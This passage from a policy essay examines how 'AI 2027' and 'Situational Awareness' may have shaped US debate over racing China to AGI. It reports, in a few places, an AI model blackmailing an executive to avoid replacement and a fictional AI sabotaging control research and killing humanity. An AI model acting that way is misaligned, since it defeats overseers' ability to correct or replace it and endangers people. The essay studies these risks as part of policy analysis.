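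Most of this concerns research and what companies disclose. Kokotajlo wanted developers to publish their safety cases (their arguments for why a system is safe) and the values they train into their models. He also wanted employees to be free to talk about their own forecasts. At the least, he wanted laws that would let them tell the government about a secret intelligence explosion. He said it would be "quite bad" if China got superintelligence before the United States. He and Alexander explained to Patel that in "AI 2027" a company deliberately alarms the president with demonstrations of its AI, then uses the alarm to lobby for less red tape and faster progress. Kokotajlo thought this alliance between the company and the government would be bad. Someone can accept his whole case for transparency and still regard public warnings as attention hazards.

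Kokotajlo thought that once AI systems had completely automated a company's research, the company should tell everyone and show them demonstrations. He hoped society would then begin to "freak out" and more people would get involved. But a developer proving that automated research works would advertise it better than any essay could. Similarly, Stalin made the atomic bomb a top priority only after Hiroshima had shown him that one could be built.

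### Accuracy first, powerful readers third

Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027". In another reply on the project's blog, he said its top priority is to be correct, and its second is to explain the ideas clearly and engagingly to a wide audience. Reaching particular powerful groups is "maybe third", although the project does talk to people in government and to both American parties.

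A sceptical reader found this order baffling and wrote that anyone who expected an intelligence explosion in 2027 should be lobbying Congress instead of perfecting a forecast. Kokotajlo answered that forecasting was his skill and that others would be better at advocacy. He had never said that only a year or two was left, since his median had been 2028 and a colleague's was later. He also complained that some people accused him of panicking while this reader accused him of not panicking enough.

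"AI 2027" came out before the group behind it had made any policy proposals, because Kokotajlo and his co-authors wanted to predict first and recommend later. Its early readers therefore had to decide for themselves what to do about the forecast. Because the group wrote for everyone, it could not choose which readers would act. Some critics thought the forecast might help bring about what it predicted.

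### Did the silence achieve anything?

There is no good evidence that researchers slowed AI down by staying quiet. MIRI's case is the easiest to judge. MIRI said that practical AI researchers were not using the theories it had already published, so they probably lost little when it stopped publishing. It also wrote that leaks would matter less if deep learning was already close to AGI, because its ideas would then have too little time to influence how people built AI. Deep learning has since advanced so quickly that AI systems write most of the code at leading developers. The danger MIRI was guarding against now looks smaller than it did in 2018, though outsiders cannot assess its unpublished results.

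Withheld ideas can stay unused for years. Around 2014, one forum participant thought of applying image-generation methods to music, told nobody, and saw the first similar paper in 2018. But the participant could not say whether a blog post would have led to that paper sooner, and the same doubt applies to every forecast kept private. Developers also had the scaling results and commercial reasons to act on them.

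The harms of withholding forecasts are easier to see. If people who expect AGI soon keep quiet and people who expect it late do not, published forecasts will be later, on average, than what forecasters believe. For example, if five forecasters expect AGI in 2030 and five expect it in 2050, their average is 2040. If four of the first group say nothing, the average of the published forecasts is about 2047, and an official who relies on it will expect to have seven more years to prepare than the full group's average implies.

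Alexander told Patel that the typical forecast on Metaculus, a public prediction site, was around 2050 in 2020, about 2040 two or three years before their interview, and 2030 by April 2025. Much of that shift must be a response to AI progressing faster than most observers expected. But at least some of the people who expected rapid progress were avoiding the subject in public or being evasive about their reasons, which may have helped keep the earlier forecasts late.

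It is less certain that franker forecasts would have changed policy. A commenter on *Enough about AI timelines*, a forum post, argues that evidence-based forecasts had already drawn the attention of people in governments to AGI when they would otherwise have been busy with other problems. The person who replied doubted that timelines are a good way to persuade officials or the public, and suggested that officials will listen once more voters are worried. Patel's experience supports this doubt. A prominent Washington journalist had just told him that none of the political leaders the journalist spoke to recognised the possibility of much stronger AI, let alone superintelligence. By then the idea of imminent AGI had been popular among US policy specialists for more than two years, so it had evidently spread slowly from them to elected politicians.

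Earlier forecasts would have been most valuable for preparations that take a long time but have few downsides. One example is the legal protection Kokotajlo wanted for whistleblowers, which would do little harm even if no intelligence explosion ever came. In 2021, though, he would have been asking legislators to prepare for products that did not yet exist, and an ending to his story would probably have changed few votes. That excuse became much weaker after ChatGPT, but he spent most of the next two years working at OpenAI and did not publish a full account of the intelligence explosion until April 2025.

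## Did "Situational Awareness" push the US government towards a race?

On 4 June 2024, ten months before "AI 2027" appeared, Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page series of online essays about the intelligence explosion. He had also worked at OpenAI, on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Some people in AI safety already knew his work, but Fortune (2025) reports that to most people he seemed to appear overnight. Unlike Kokotajlo's group, which held back its policy advice, Aschenbrenner wrote that the United States had to reach superintelligence before China. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and some people who fear AI blamed the essays.

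### From automated researchers to a national project

In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner argues that AI could match the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027. By then, there would be enough chips to run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million such researchers, compared with the few hundred people at a leading laboratory in 2024. He estimates that people were making AI algorithms about three times more efficient every year. Ten years at that rate would multiply efficiency by about 100,000, and he thinks automated researchers could make the same gain in a year or less.

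Aschenbrenner does not assume that a million times more research effort would make progress a million times faster, mainly because the automated researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips for experiments. But he expects them to get at least ten times more out of the same chips by avoiding bugs, testing ideas in small models and predicting which experiments would fail. Whitfill and Wu later used data to study how much the supply of chips would limit progress, and were much less sure. Aschenbrenner also guesses that the hardest parts of a researcher's job to automate might delay the speedup by a couple of years. He passes on an objection from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academics contribute so little to progress at the leading developers if extra research effort matters so much.

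In the essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how decisive a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can be. The American-led coalition destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so he thinks a lead of a year or two could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

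"Situational Awareness" argued that China was behind but could catch up. China's factories could already make adequate AI chips, though less efficiently than the best foreign ones. China was also much better at building power stations, having added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. And it could steal the algorithms, because American developers guarded them so badly.

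Aschenbrenner therefore predicts in *IV. The Project* that the US government will take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028. The leading developers would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies might remain private and work under contract, as Boeing does for the Pentagon. He thinks companies should not develop AGI alone because no chief executive should command such a powerful weapon, no private company could keep Chinese spies out, and competition could push all the developers to rush through the intelligence explosion.

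### Fear as a reason to hurry

In *V. Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner calls his position "AGI realism" and gives it three tenets, which are that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that "We need to not screw it up." On the last, he warns that AI is like an alien species that people cannot yet fully control, and that nobody has taken the danger seriously enough. But he considers the risks manageable, and he rejects both the "doomers" who want to pause AI indefinitely and the enthusiasts who deny that there is much to fear. He also had money at stake, since he mentions having bet on the chipmaker Nvidia in early 2023, and he later ran an investment fund.

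The danger of an intelligence explosion is part of Aschenbrenner's case for racing, because he thinks it is greatest when rivals are close together. If the United States had a two-year lead and needed to stop for six months during the explosion to make sure its systems were safe, it would still be 18 months ahead. With a two-month lead, it would fall four months behind, so it probably wouldn't stop.

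In the earlier example with two rivals, danger rises with their total effort, so rivals who understand the danger slow down. If danger instead falls as the gap between them widens, a frightened leader should speed up. A reader can therefore accept everything Aschenbrenner writes about losing control of AI and still want the United States to go faster. Unlike Karnofsky's imagined friend, Aschenbrenner had taken in both halves of the message.

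The weakness of this strategy is that the size of the lead also depends on China. Aschenbrenner expects China to mount a formidable effort once it sees how fast AI is progressing, and it would probably notice a trillion-dollar American project. He dismisses a treaty made during the race as "fanciful" because either side could gain so much by breaking it. He would rather offer China a share of the benefits once the United States has clearly won. But he also writes that the incentives to strike first will be tremendous, which gives China a reason to act before the United States makes that offer. *The Manhattan Trap* makes the same objection to racing in general.

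In the essay on the project, Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that he is predicting a government project rather than calling for one. But the prediction is hard to separate from advice. A few pages later he reasons that if the project is inevitable, "earlier seems better", because officials will need a couple of years to prepare. Altman's 2015 email to Musk moved similarly from prediction to action. If no government would otherwise have started such a project, Aschenbrenner's advice could cause the race it was meant to prepare for.

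He also describes raising the idea of a government project with friends in San Francisco. Most were surprised because, he writes, they "simply haven't considered the possibility", but most found it obvious once they did. This is close to how an attention hazard works, since the idea contains no secret and Aschenbrenner only had to make people think about it. However, his friends were already building AI and did not control a federal budget, so their reactions may not show how government officials would respond.

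### Readers in Washington

The essays quickly reached people who follow politics. On 23 June, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024) listed their main points for a general audience, including the prediction that superintelligence would become the country's most important defence project. By August, Kannegieter (2024) was arguing in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, that the assumptions behind their 2027 date needed more scrutiny.

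In late September, about six weeks before her father won the presidential election, Ivanka Trump publicly recommended the essays on X. A commenter on the forum post *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (Larks, 2024) thought this might matter more than anything the commission did, because Donald Trump pays so much attention to personal loyalty. This was a guess about his character, and the commenter gave no evidence that he had read or discussed the essays.

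Patel learned from the Washington journalist in 2025 that most politicians had not absorbed the argument, despite the wide attention it had received. If the essays changed policy, it was more likely through a few advisers and officials than through Congress as a whole.

### What the commission recommended

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to study the relationship between the two countries and advise lawmakers. The commission has no power to spend money or start programmes. Its annual report, published on 19 November 2024, made 32 recommendations. The one on AGI came first, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology.

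In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It wanted the government to be able to sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before others. Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, reported for Reuters that the commission gave no specific investment strategy.

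The chapter's evidence does not show that the United States was about to lose such a race. The commission found that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. It cited an estimate that Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. Engineers and industry insiders put Chinese generative AI at least a year behind, and the chairman of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, said two years. The commission also described Chinese strengths, such as more than $150 billion in state investment in semiconductors since 2014, and noted China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. But it did not claim in its discussion of AI that China was trying to build AGI.

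One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, did make that claim. He told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI." Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells AI to the US military.

Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes about AI and geopolitics, searched the report for evidence of this and found none. AGI came up only a handful of times in almost 800 pages, always in the recommendations. Lovely pointed out that China's 2017 AI plan set a target for the size of its AI industry that looked like ordinary industrial growth. He also found basic errors, including references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and a definition of AGI that requires it both to match people and to surpass the best of them. He compared the report to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear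 missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union actually had four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens.

One reader welcomed the criticism overall but objected that a public plan from 2017 reveals little about what China's leaders privately wanted in 2024, and that technical slips do not make AGI any less important. Lovely replied that if a commission devoted to China could not find evidence of an AGI race, there probably wasn't one. That is reasonable, although a secret programme would leave little trace in public documents. The commission's errors matter less than its lack of evidence, because it could confuse the names of chatbots and still be right about China's plans.

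### The commissioners' explanation

Early in 2025 Axios interviewed two commissioners, Michael Kuiken and Randall Schriver. Kuiken said he had proposed the idea of an AGI project to his colleagues. He had told them to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than they thought. By then DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a model much closer to the American ones than many people expected, and Schriver called the timing helpful.

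DeepSeek is evidence for Kuiken's point that China might be closer than it looked, but not for Helberg's claim about what the Chinese government intended. Kuiken's argument hardly depends on Helberg's claim, because if the United States should always assume that it is about to be surprised, no reassuring evidence about China could count against a project.

The interviewer also asked how the commission had accounted for the danger of people losing control of AGI. Kuiken answered that he would rather the US government had the technology than the Chinese government. He added that "there are definitely risks along the way" and that people would have to confront them. This is almost exactly the reaction Karnofsky feared from national security officials. Kuiken did not deny the danger, but he treated it as something to discuss during the race rather than a reason to question the race.

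### Did the idea come from the essays?

The timing is consistent with the essays having influenced the commission. Kuiken is not among the commissioners listed in the record of a hearing on 1 February 2024, so he must have proposed the project to them between then and November. Aschenbrenner published the essays during that period. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the government might secure such a project, says the idea had been familiar in Silicon Valley for years and credits the essays with bringing it into the mainstream.

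The wish to beat China predates "Situational Awareness". At that hearing, Helberg said that "parity means the West is losing" and that technological dominance should be America's "north star" (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, 2024). He reasoned that if China, with four times as many people, became as productive as the United States, it could have an economy four times as large and perhaps a military to match. This argument does not depend on AGI, which Helberg did not mention in his opening statement. A year later, Kuiken called the AGI project a "strategic North Star", which sounds more like Helberg than Aschenbrenner.

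The comparison with the Manhattan Project also predated "Situational Awareness". Altman had used it with Musk in 2015 and with US intelligence officials in 2017. The commissioners could have picked up the idea from companies, colleagues or the general talk of AGI that followed ChatGPT.

A comparison of the two proposals gives some further clues.

| | "Situational Awareness" | The commission |
|---|---|---|
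| What to build | AGI, then superintelligence | AGI |
| Why hurry | China could win a decisive military advantage | China could take the lead, perhaps by surprise |
| Who would build it | Merged companies working closely with the government | Companies under long government contracts |
| Protection from spies | Essential, including a secure site and constant vetting | No measures for AI laboratories in the AGI recommendation |
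| Safety | Build a long lead and spend some of it on safety | Nothing in the AGI recommendation |

If Kuiken took the idea from the essays, he left out most of what Aschenbrenner thought would make it safe. The commission's proposal also doesn't mention an intelligence explosion, which most clearly separates the essays from ordinary worry about China. Anyone persuaded that automated researchers would produce superintelligence within a year or so of AGI would have had a strong reason to mention it. The omission suggests that the essays were at most one influence among several.

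The people who blamed the essays in the forum discussion offered no citation, meeting or testimony connecting the essays to the commission. Kuiken did not mention Aschenbrenner in the published part of his interview, but this is weak evidence either way, because Axios had shortened the conversation and nobody asked where the idea came from. Most likely, the essays made an AGI project easier to propose in Washington, and the commissioners had their own motive for proposing it. Without the essays, the commissioners would probably still have urged Congress to outspend China on AI, though perhaps without making AGI the goal.

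### Whether the AI safety community was responsible

The day after the recommendation, one participant in that discussion wrote that they had cried all day. The participant called an arms race about the least safe way to develop AI and added, "And we contributed to this." Many important people had read Aschenbrenner's essays, which built on earlier work by others in the community.

Others rejected the collective "we". One participant did not feel responsible and could not see what they might have done to prevent the recommendation. Another agreed that the essays had probably been influential, but asked whether anyone had made Aschenbrenner write the chapter about China as he did. This participant thought the community's consensus was against starting a conflict between great powers.

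Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, answered that a significant part of Aschenbrenner's influence and intellectual growth came from the community and its main ideas. He doubted Aschenbrenner would have written the essays without it, or without mentors such as Karnofsky. If Habryka is right, Karnofsky helped train a writer who did much to spread the competition frame. But someone who teaches a student that AI could be extremely powerful is not responsible for everything the student concludes. Aschenbrenner added a theory of military power and a view of China that many of the people who taught him about AI risk did not share.

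Many people in AI policy had supported export controls on advanced chips. One participant in the discussion argued that these controls were enough by themselves to start an arms race, because they were a declaration of hostility and pushed the two economies apart. The participant thought that someone who wanted to prevent a race could hardly have chosen a worse policy. Habryka would not go that far, but at the time he had thought the controls were likely to make a race worse.

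The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission itself found that the controls limited China's access to the best chips but also spurred its chip industry to develop faster and spend more, which partly supports this criticism. Defenders of the controls can answer that a rival with fewer chips is less able to race, however much it wants to. People worried about AI could have influenced the rivalry more directly through the controls, which became government policy in 2022, than through "Situational Awareness", whose effect on the commission nobody has documented.

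### What the government did next

Congress did not rush to act on the recommendation. When the commissioners spoke to Axios in early 2025, they were still presenting their report to legislators and officials, and most of Congress was busy with the budget. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the essays with events up to 21 May 2026 and found that most of the forecasts about technology and infrastructure were holding up much better than the political ones. The developers had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used its emergency powers over industry for such a project. It had even loosened the export controls that Aschenbrenner had praised.

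He expected the project to begin by 2027 or 2028, so his deadline has not passed. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* therefore treats that prediction as unresolved, and notes that national security agencies were becoming more involved in AI. But Congress did not take the immediate action that the commission wanted.

The nearest thing to a Manhattan Project for AI is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the wartime project. It tells the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, where researchers can train AI models for science and use AI agents to run experiments. Like the commission's proposal, the mission invokes the Manhattan Project and involves private companies, but its stated goals are discoveries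 in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and advanced materials, and the order does not set out to build AGI. The mission also depends on money that Congress provides separately.

A proposal can provoke a rival even if nobody funds it. Nine days after the commission published its report, China Daily (2024), a state-run newspaper, reported that the commission wanted a "Manhattan Project-like" AI initiative to compete with China, and also wanted to end China's normal trading status with the United States. A Chinese official who mistook the AI recommendation for US policy would have had a reason to start the programme that Helberg said already existed. There is little public sign that this happened, since China's main AI strategy still does not mention AGI.

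## How did policymakers read "AI 2027"?

It is hard to show that any official acted on "Situational Awareness", but there is clearer evidence that "AI 2027" reached government. About seven weeks after it came out, JD Vance said in an interview that he had read it. He also answered a question about pausing AI, and people who worry about an intelligence explosion disagree about whether his answer was good news.

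### The story and its two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a bigger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. Co-author Eli Lifland said on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they wrote it as a story because people often said AI might take over but didn't work out what that would look like. He added that a story feels more real than an abstract argument and that more readers finish it. About a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

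The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By early 2026 its AI systems have made its software research 1.5 times as fast as it would be with humans alone. Early in 2027 they have almost completely automated coding, and China, which had been well behind, steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) of OpenBrain's best model. That leaves China only months behind. AI systems then take over the research as well, and by December they are superintelligent.

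In "AI 2027", people at OpenBrain notice signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control. The company carries on, so an employee resigns and leaks a memo to the New York Times. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down, and the story follows each outcome to a separate ending.

- In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps going. Its AI builds successors that share its own goals, and the government comes to depend on them. The United States and China sign a deal to end their rivalry, unaware that neither country's AI is on its side. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.
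- In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain spends a few months switching to a safer way of building AI, and this works, although nobody can be sure of it at the time. The United States makes a deal with China, whose own AI is out of its control. The Chinese Communist Party gives way to pro-democracy protests, and people settle the solar system.

The authors thought the race ending was more likely. They included the good ending partly to show what success might require, and partly so that readers wouldn't think they were certain of disaster. Lifland said they had tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe took much longer than two or three months, but couldn't find a version of world politics that seemed realistic. The good ending they published therefore depends on a short pause, which America can take because it is ahead. An official could read "AI 2027" as a reason to support a pause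 or to seek a lead.

### What the authors really expected

The authors did not all expect AGI in 2027. That year was Kokotajlo's median forecast when he and Lifland began writing in early 2024, meaning he thought AGI was as likely to come before then as after. By publication, his median had moved to 2028. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, an earlier milestone in the story, was 2030. They kept the original timeline because moving the plot a year or two later would have required a lot of rewriting.

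The authors could defend the title "AI 2027" because 2027 was still about the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, and the most likely year can be earlier than the median. Suppose the chance of AGI arriving is 20% in 2027 and 15% in each of the next two years, with the rest spread thinly over the following decades. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but there is an even chance that AGI will not arrive before 2030.

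The authors acknowledged this publicly. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander announced the scenario under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median estimates were later. But few busy people read notes, and the title gives only one year. Lifland told AXRP that the name had made people focus on the date more than the authors expected. One forum commenter thought the name sacrificed the authors' credibility to make them sound like prophets.

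### Vance on a pause

In mid-May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo about the scenario in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Douthat opened by asking whether people would merge with "some kind of machine god" or be destroyed by their own creation. A few days later he met Vance in Rome, the day after Pope Leo XIV's inaugural mass.

In The New York Times' *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), Vance told Douthat that he was worried about AI and had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", though he had not listened to the episode. Douthat then asked whether the US government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up "all enslaved" to AI controlled by China.

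*SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critical post on LessWrong, treats this answer as proof that the warning "failed completely", since the hope was that the White House would take a pause seriously and Vance saw a pause as a way to lose to China. On this view, Vance heard only half the message, like Karnofsky's friend. The post suggests that Alexander's rewriting may be to blame, because it made the text more entertaining and let the techno-thriller about China crowd out the argument about safety. Only readers who already cared a great deal about AI safety would see that argument as the main point.

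Another reader called this uncharitable. American policy specialists have spent more than a decade on competition with China, and they usually respond to any new technology by saying that the United States must win. A vice-president treating a pause as even conceivable was therefore, in this reader's view, an extremely good result for a single piece of writing.

The hopeful reading overstates the scenario's influence, because it was Douthat who brought up the pause. The gloomy reading overstates it too, because officials were already worried about China before April 2025 and Vance could have given the same answer without reading "AI 2027".

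The rest of the interview is better evidence of what he took from it. Vance expected AI to make most workers more productive without replacing them, and pointed out that there are more bank tellers today than when cash machines arrived. He thought truck drivers might get more sleep and higher wages. He was much more worried about lonely teenagers forming relationships with chatbots, and about the collapse of cybersecurity. Douthat remarked that this implied a fairly slow pace of change. Someone who believed that AI would automate nearly all work within a few years would be unlikely to use bank tellers as a precedent, so Vance had probably not accepted the forecast's main claim. If so, the scenario had not convinced him of how much there was to gain from AI or how soon it could become dangerous.

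Vance's question about China was still a good one. One commenter pointed out that China doesn't pause in either ending, and that in both it ends up with an AI it cannot control. The answer in "AI 2027" is that the United States could stop for a few months without China's agreement, since it does so in the slowdown ending and comes out well. But Lifland admits that the characters in that ending are lucky and could not have been confident of success. An official who did not want to rely on luck might want a verified agreement with China or a longer lead, and seeking a longer lead would mean racing again.

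### The June 2025 hearing

On 25 June 2025, a few weeks after Vance's interview, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which deals with competition between the United States and China, held a hearing on AI. According to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), 14 members and three witnesses spoke, and five of the 17 mentioned AGI or superintelligence by name.

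| Speaker | What they said about AGI or superintelligence | Used as a reason to |
|---|---|---|
| Ritchie Torres, member | The first country to reach superintelligence will probably be the superpower of the century | Race |
| Jill Tokuda, member | Superintelligence is an existential threat, and any country might lose control of it, including the United States | Regulate |
| Raja Krishnamoorthi, member | China is making an all-out push to dominate AGI, but nobody should release AGI until it is known to be safe | Do both |
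| Mark Beall, witness | America must win the commercial race, but superintelligence is "humanity against time" | Do both |
| Neal Dunn, member | Asked what mistakes Congress might make in an "AGI world" | Neither |

The count leaves out most of the enthusiasm for racing, because speakers could argue for racing without mentioning AGI. This makes the hearing look more balanced than it was. Its subtitle was "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The chairman, John Moolenaar, opened by comparing AI to the space race and describing a new Cold War, and Zach Nunn called AI the Manhattan Project of this generation.

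The count also leaves out Jack Clark of Anthropic, who preferred the phrase "powerful AI". He expected it by late 2026 or early 2027, and told the committee that winning the race was necessary but that developers also had to get safety right.

Several speakers turned the danger of losing control into another reason to beat China. Krishnamoorthi showed a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of rogue machines. He said that China was trying to dominate this kind of technology, which would "surveil and suppress us at every turn". Clark described an experiment in which his company's model tried to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and said that Americans could manage such risks at home but not in China. A machine that obeys nobody is dangerous whoever builds it, but describing it as a Chinese problem can make building one first sound like the safe choice.

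Dusty Johnson's reaction was the plainest. He said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, and that anyone who felt no urgency wasn't paying attention. He concluded, "We have got to win." When he then asked whether too much attention to safety might slow the country down, one of the witnesses, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken, answered "Absolutely".

The hearing came closest to the plot of "AI 2027" in a question from Nathaniel Moran. He said he had learned that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development, sometimes in ways that people could not control. He still wanted the technology, and asked how the United States could "best harness" automated AI research while making sure that Chinese systems did not gain the same abilities.

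Both witnesses who replied to Moran tried to bring him back to the danger. Clark said nobody would want an AI system to design its own successor if it occasionally tries to blackmail people, and warned that a country that neglected this problem would lose the race. Moran had also asked what red line the Chinese must not be allowed to cross. Beall put it at the point where an AI system can build its successors, a line that applies to American developers too, and said the government had to be involved in testing by then. Moran "absolutely" agreed, then ended by repeating that the United States had to win.

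None of this shows what effect "AI 2027" had, because nobody at the hearing mentioned it. Congress also set up this committee to deal with competition from the Chinese Communist Party, so its members were more likely than most to think about winning. The transcript does show that hearing about danger did not make these legislators choose between racing and regulating. Beall asked for classified tests of whether people might lose control of advanced AI, and for a narrow discussion with China if loss of control seemed imminent. He also asked for "deregulation and acceleration", so members who already wanted to race could agree with part of his testimony.

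### How it might look from Beijing

A guest on *Nathan Goes to China #3*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about US-China relations, argues that "AI 2027" and "Situational Awareness" "hyperstition the race". A hyperstition is a fiction that comes true because people act on it.

"AI 2027" could alarm an official in Beijing. In the race ending, China's AI helps to kill everyone. In the slowdown ending, which is meant to be the happy one, the Communist Party loses power and the United States controls a world government. Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a discussion of the scenario, notes that the party's fall and American control are both presented as good news. Falling behind doesn't turn out well for the party in either ending, so the slowdown ending, though meant to reassure American readers, might persuade a Chinese reader who took the forecast seriously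 to speed up AI development.

There is little sign that Chinese leaders reacted this way. In the scenario, the Chinese Communist Party merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority in mid-2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that this did not seem to have happened. They say they are not China experts, but a merger on that scale would be hard to hide.

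### Could the forecast make itself come true?

The most developed criticism of "AI 2027" came from Saffron Huang, a researcher on AI's societal impacts who works at Anthropic and previously worked at the UK AI Safety Institute. Shortly after publication, she wrote on Twitter that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She argued that because "AI 2027" advertised its authors' forecasting skill and told one smooth, detailed story, most readers would think the near future was more or less inevitable.

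Huang noticed a footnote, inside an information box, saying that the authors hoped the scenario would not happen. She asked why they had put this in a footnote, and why "AI 2027" does not point out where people could change the outcome. At the end, "AI 2027" reminds readers that the scenario is a forecast and not a recommendation, but Huang wanted to know what the authors would recommend instead.

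She developed the argument in her conversation with Reboot, saying that forecasters are part of the world they describe and that well-known ones can change it. Her example of a self-fulfilling prediction was venture capital, where investors fund whatever everyone expects to succeed and the money helps it succeed. She also objected that the fate of humanity in "AI 2027" depends on whether a committee votes six to four or four to six, which gives almost all readers nothing to do. A friend of hers who worked in AI safety had found the scenario depressing and discouraging.

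According to Huang, Kokotajlo gave three replies. First, he did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but he didn't think the scenario would have that much influence. Second, he said the group would later publish a positive vision and policy proposals, which would make more sense to people who understood where things were heading by default. Third, he thought there were "no adults in the room", so a broad public conversation was better than asking a handful of powerful people to use their influence privately. Huang thought this made sense, but thought Kokotajlo probably underrated his influence and could have waited to publish everything together.

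She was right about the influence. Lifland told AXRP that the attention was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and the vice-president was among the readers. Her suggestion about timing is harder to judge. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group released its proposals in July 2026, arguing for delaying superintelligence to 2040. Waiting for them would have meant staying silent for another 15 months, but a page of provisional advice in April 2025 would have answered much of her complaint without any delay.

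Huang's criticism covers two ways for a forecast to come true. A belief that AI is inevitable encourages people who might have resisted to give up because they think resistance is useless, and it encourages people who might have held back to start building because they think somebody else will. Huang was mainly concerned about despair, while critics who talk about attention hazards fear the rush to build.

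An accurate forecast can still do harm, so the best defence of "AI 2027", that it aimed to be accurate, does not show that it was harmless. Suppose that the chance of an uncontrolled race would be 20% without any forecast, and that each percentage point in a published forecast raises the real chance by half a point. A forecaster who publishes 40% will be exactly right, because 20 + 20 = 40, but will have doubled the risk. Now suppose that the chance would have been 60%, and that each published point frightens people into reducing it by half a point. A forecast of 40% is again exactly right, because 60 − 20 = 40, but it has cut the risk by a third. These numbers are invented, but they show that equally accurate forecasts can raise or lower the risk, depending on how readers respond.

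The known responses were mixed. Lifland thought people who came into AI safety through "AI 2027" had a clearer picture of the danger than those who came by other routes. Huang's friend, who was already in the field, felt discouraged. The authors had also hoped readers would write rival scenarios, which would have shown more of the choices Huang wanted to see. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027 media reactions criticism* welcomes one of these, "An Optimistic 2027 Timeline", but Lifland said there were fewer good ones than he wanted.

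Events since then give some evidence against the idea that governments are making the forecast come true. If they were, its political predictions should have been especially accurate. But the predicted merger of China's AI projects had not happened by August 2026, and the forecast's biggest error was about how prominent AI would become in public opinion, although the authors suspected that they had chosen a poor survey to measure it. This does not rule out an effect on companies and investors, who can act without a vote.

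### The dates move later, then earlier

After publication, the authors' median forecasts moved one to three years later, and some readers felt cheated. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry at having been, in Marcus's words, "sold a bill of goods".

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims that AGI is near, had called the scenario a work of fiction when it came out. He now wrote that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term "and never was", and that the United States had built its policy and much of its economy around a fantasy. He thought the White House took its cues from podcasts that had been "all in" on "AI 2027". In his view, the later dates were a reason to stop racing as well as to stop worrying.

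Marcus exaggerates the influence of "AI 2027" on policy. Washington was already treating AGI as a race well before the scenario was published in April 2025, so it cannot have been the foundation of that approach. But Krishnan's reaction, if Marcus describes it fairly, shows the damage to credibility that some researchers had feared when they kept their own forecast dates private.

Some of the anger was based on confusion. In January 2026, newspapers carried headlines such as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that recent articles contained substantial errors. The group's new forecasting model had displayed Lifland's numbers by default, and journalists attributed them to Kokotajlo, whose dates were several years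 earlier. The group changed the default.

The table gives the authors' forecasts at four points. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman coder is similar but somewhat stronger. With a superhuman AI researcher, a company would rather depend on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

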